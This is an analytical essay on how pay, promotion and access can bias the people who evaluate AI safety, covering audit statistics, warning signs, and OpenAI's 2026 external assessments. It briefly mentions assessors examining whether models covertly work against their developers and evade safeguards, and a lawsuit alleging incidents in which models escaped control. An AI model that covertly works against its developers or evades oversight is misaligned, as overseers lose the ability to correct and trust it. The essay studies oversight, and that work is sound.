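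*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for judging a company's safety framework, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to help graders decide. One indicator is whether the company encourages the people who implement the framework to comply with it. The researchers suggest both rewarding and recognizing compliance and imposing disciplinary and financial consequences for breaches. Another indicator is whether the people who oversee the framework are separate from those who implement it, and a third is whether implementers are protected from interference by, for example, the product team.

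These indicators cover much of the problem, but a company could satisfy the one on incentives and still have an evaluator who softens her findings. If the framework requires a biology test, she complies by running it, whether she then writes "needs further testing" or "should not ship". Graders also give a single grade for each criterion, and incentives are one of four indicators under theirs. A company with clear responsibilities and good monitoring might get a B while paying its evaluators launch bonuses. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and that the grades depend on judgment.

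"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to apply its rubric: a survey of outside experts, a survey followed by a workshop where the experts can revise their grades, or an audit. Published frameworks hardly mention pay, so outside experts who have only the framework can't grade it, but an auditor with access to confidential documents and staff could.

### An internal auditor

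Jonas Schuett, one of the rubric's three authors, had already proposed in *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI developers employ such auditors themselves. An internal audit department checks whether a company's risk management works, and reports to the board instead of to senior managers. Schuett argued that it could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and give whistleblowers someone to contact. He also warned that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on its auditors' ability to spot bad practices.

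Internal auditors could examine ratings and bonuses without sending personal files outside the company. But they are employees too, and if they own shares, they have the same financial interest in the next launch as the people they check. The list of protected roles should therefore include them, and the directors should set their pay.

### Were objectors promoted less often?

The first question for an auditor will probably be whether people who object to releases do worse afterwards. Suppose 20 employees objected to a release last year and 200 comparable colleagues did not. The company promoted 4 of the 20 objectors (20%) and 60 of the 200 others (30%). With only 20 objectors, that gap of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

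The standard error measures how far a gap like this typically strays from its true value through luck alone. For two promotion rates it is:

standard error = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.095

The standard error is 9.5 percentage points, about the same size as the observed gap. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they take a difference seriously. The 95% range for the objectors' promotion rate runs from 29 points below their colleagues' rate to 9 points above it. If objectors had the same 30% chance of promotion as everyone else, the company would still promote 4 or fewer out of 20 almost a quarter of the time.

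Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of objectors, so adding more colleagues would barely help. The company would need four years of identical results, covering 80 objectors and 800 others, before the standard error fell to 4.8 points and the gap reached just over two standard errors. By then it would probably have changed its criteria, and many people would have been counted several times. A small sample also can't show that the company isn't penalizing objectors, because a real penalty of 10 points would usually go undetected.

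#### How the count can mislead

The answer also depends on who counts as an objector. Suppose the 20 are people who wrote "should not ship", and 15 of the other 200 wrote "needs further testing". If the company promoted 7 of those 15, counting all 15 as objectors eliminates the gap, with promotions for 11 of 35 objectors (31%) and 53 of 185 others (29%). Auditors should therefore define "objector" before they see any promotion results.

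Omitting people who have left can also distort the figures. If five more objectors resigned or lost their jobs before the promotion round, counting them lowers the rate from 4 in 20 to 4 in 25. An auditor who starts from the list of promotion candidates will miss them.

A harder problem is that fear may affect who objects. At a company where objecting is dangerous, perhaps only the most admired researchers dare to do it, and they would have had a 50% chance of promotion if they had kept quiet. If the company promotes 30% of them, their promotion rate matches everyone else's, even though objecting lowered each one's chance by 20 percentage points.

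Comparing each person's ratings before and after an objection deals with part of this. Ratings also provide more information than promotions, because everybody gets one every year. Suppose the 20 objectors' average bonus factor drops from 1.08 to 1.00 while their colleagues' stays level, and individual factors typically move by 0.15 from one year to the next. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.035, so the drop of 0.08 is more than two standard errors, which is clearer evidence than the same 20 people's promotions gave. Unusually high ratings tend to fall the next year anyway, so the auditor should compare the objectors with colleagues who started with equally high ratings.

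#### Reviewing the cases one by one

There are so few people that an auditor has time to read every file. An outside panel could judge the 20 objectors' promotion cases again, mixed with those of 40 similar colleagues. The panel would read the work itself, including any objection, under the same anonymous conditions as peer reviewers.

Suppose the company promoted 4 of the 20 objectors and 12 of their 40 colleagues, and the panel would have promoted 9 and 20. The panel would have been more generous to both groups, and only slightly more so to objectors, raising their rate from 20% to 45% and their colleagues' from 30% to 50%. The five extra promotions for objectors therefore don't show five injustices. The auditor would look into those five cases. If four of them had the same manager, that would be a better lead than the percentages.

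Reading the cases can also turn up direct evidence. If a reviewer calls an evaluator "not a team player" and the only example given is the evaluator's request for three more weeks of testing, that review is a problem even if nobody else at the company has one like it.

### Warning signs and the records behind them

None of the signs below proves that pay has affected a finding, and most have innocent explanations. They show an auditor where to look.

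| Warning sign | Records to examine |
|---|---|
| An evaluator's rating drops in the review after an objection | Several years of ratings, with the dates of objections |
| Conclusions become milder between the first draft and the final report | Every saved version, with the name of whoever made each change |
| Similar test results get milder wording close to a launch | Raw results, recommendations and launch dates |
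| Tests keep finding flaws, but nobody objects for a year | Test logs, messages about the flaws, and confidential interviews |
| Objections come mostly from people who have just sold shares or resigned | Vesting and sale dates, resignation dates |
| Product managers influence reviews or layoff rankings | Drafts of reviews, comments and meeting notes |
| The safety bonus pool shrinks after a delayed launch | Budgets, and the directors' approvals |
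| Evaluators transfer or leave soon after losing an argument | Transfer records, exit interviews and severance terms |

Companies need to start keeping these records before there is a dispute. Many document systems save old drafts automatically, but they don't capture a conversation in which a manager asks an evaluator to "think about the tone". The auditor therefore also needs to interview evaluators, who should be able to take part without their managers knowing.

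Keeping these records is also risky, because together they show who objected to what, how much each person owns and how dangerous an unreleased model is. A manager who got hold of them could use them to punish the people who objected. The auditor should keep names separate from ratings where possible, and give the directors only totals unless a particular case needs action.

### Whether outside evaluators escape the conflict

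Evaluators from another organisation have no manager at OpenAI or Anthropic rating them, and normally hold no unvested shares in the company they evaluate. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four such organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each will study a different part of OpenAI's work.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
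| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI chooses which staff they can talk to and can withhold material |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, within access that OpenAI agrees to |
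| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

It is unclear who pays them under these agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's earlier general policy, which was to offer all outside assessors payment, either as money or as free use of its models. Some declined, and the company said payment never depended on the results.

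That condition removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the organisation can still hope for another contract. Suppose OpenAI pays it $2 million a year, and a harsh report would lower the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points. The harsh report then has an expected cost of $400,000. An organisation that refuses the money still needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model, and its researchers may care more about that access than about the fee.

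Assessors may also hope to be bought or hired by the AI companies they assess. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an assessor's owners would have far more at stake in a possible purchase than in any fee. Researchers also move between assessors and AI companies. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI recognises the problem in its announcement, which has a heading for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. How much a cooling-off period helps depends on how long it lasts.

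#### Access

OpenAI controls the assessors' access, although the terms vary. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Under the terms Apollo announced, OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessment team. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but most of the restrictions it describes come from the assessors' own announcements.

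These terms would make it difficult for the evaluator in the invented case to get outside help. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The evaluator could hardly complain to Apollo in confidence about pressure from her manager. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in the same report that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where an auditor might find a request to soften a report.

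OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. It has reasons to be careful, since a rival would pay a great deal for its training methods. But a confidential channel for complaints about pay and pressure wouldn't need to reveal them.

Time also limits access. When two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they initially had two days on site, later extended to six. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Six people for four months is a large improvement on that.

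#### Publication

Under the sample contract terms that OpenAI released in 2025, assessors needed written approval before publishing their work, and anything they learned from using an unreleased model was confidential. Apollo Research's new terms are better. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce, by contrast, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi.

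Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit. But if the company had sixty days, a flaw found a week before a launch would become public more than seven weeks after the launch. A fair rule would give the company its sixty days only if it held the model back during that time.

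Outside evaluators therefore avoid the conflicts of interest that come from shares and promotion, but they have a new one because they depend on the company for access and perhaps for money. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. None of them is about pay, either.

#### Taking the choice of auditor away from the company

The best evidence that this dependence matters comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran the experiment and published it as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* in 2013. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random,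 paid them a fixed rate from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. It is also much easier for a second team to repeat a chimney reading than a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient. Still, AI developers could copy most of the design by paying into a common fund and letting a regulator or another independent body assign the assessors. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations have the expertise and a developer would have to trust each of them with its secrets.

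Courts can get more information than any invited assessor because they can order a company to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, and the state's attorney general alleged that OpenAI's culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case concerns 80 incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its models. The two sides may settle before any records come out, but if the case goes ahead, lawyers trying to prove what the culture rewarded would have good reason to ask for the bonus criteria and performance reviews of the people who tested those models.
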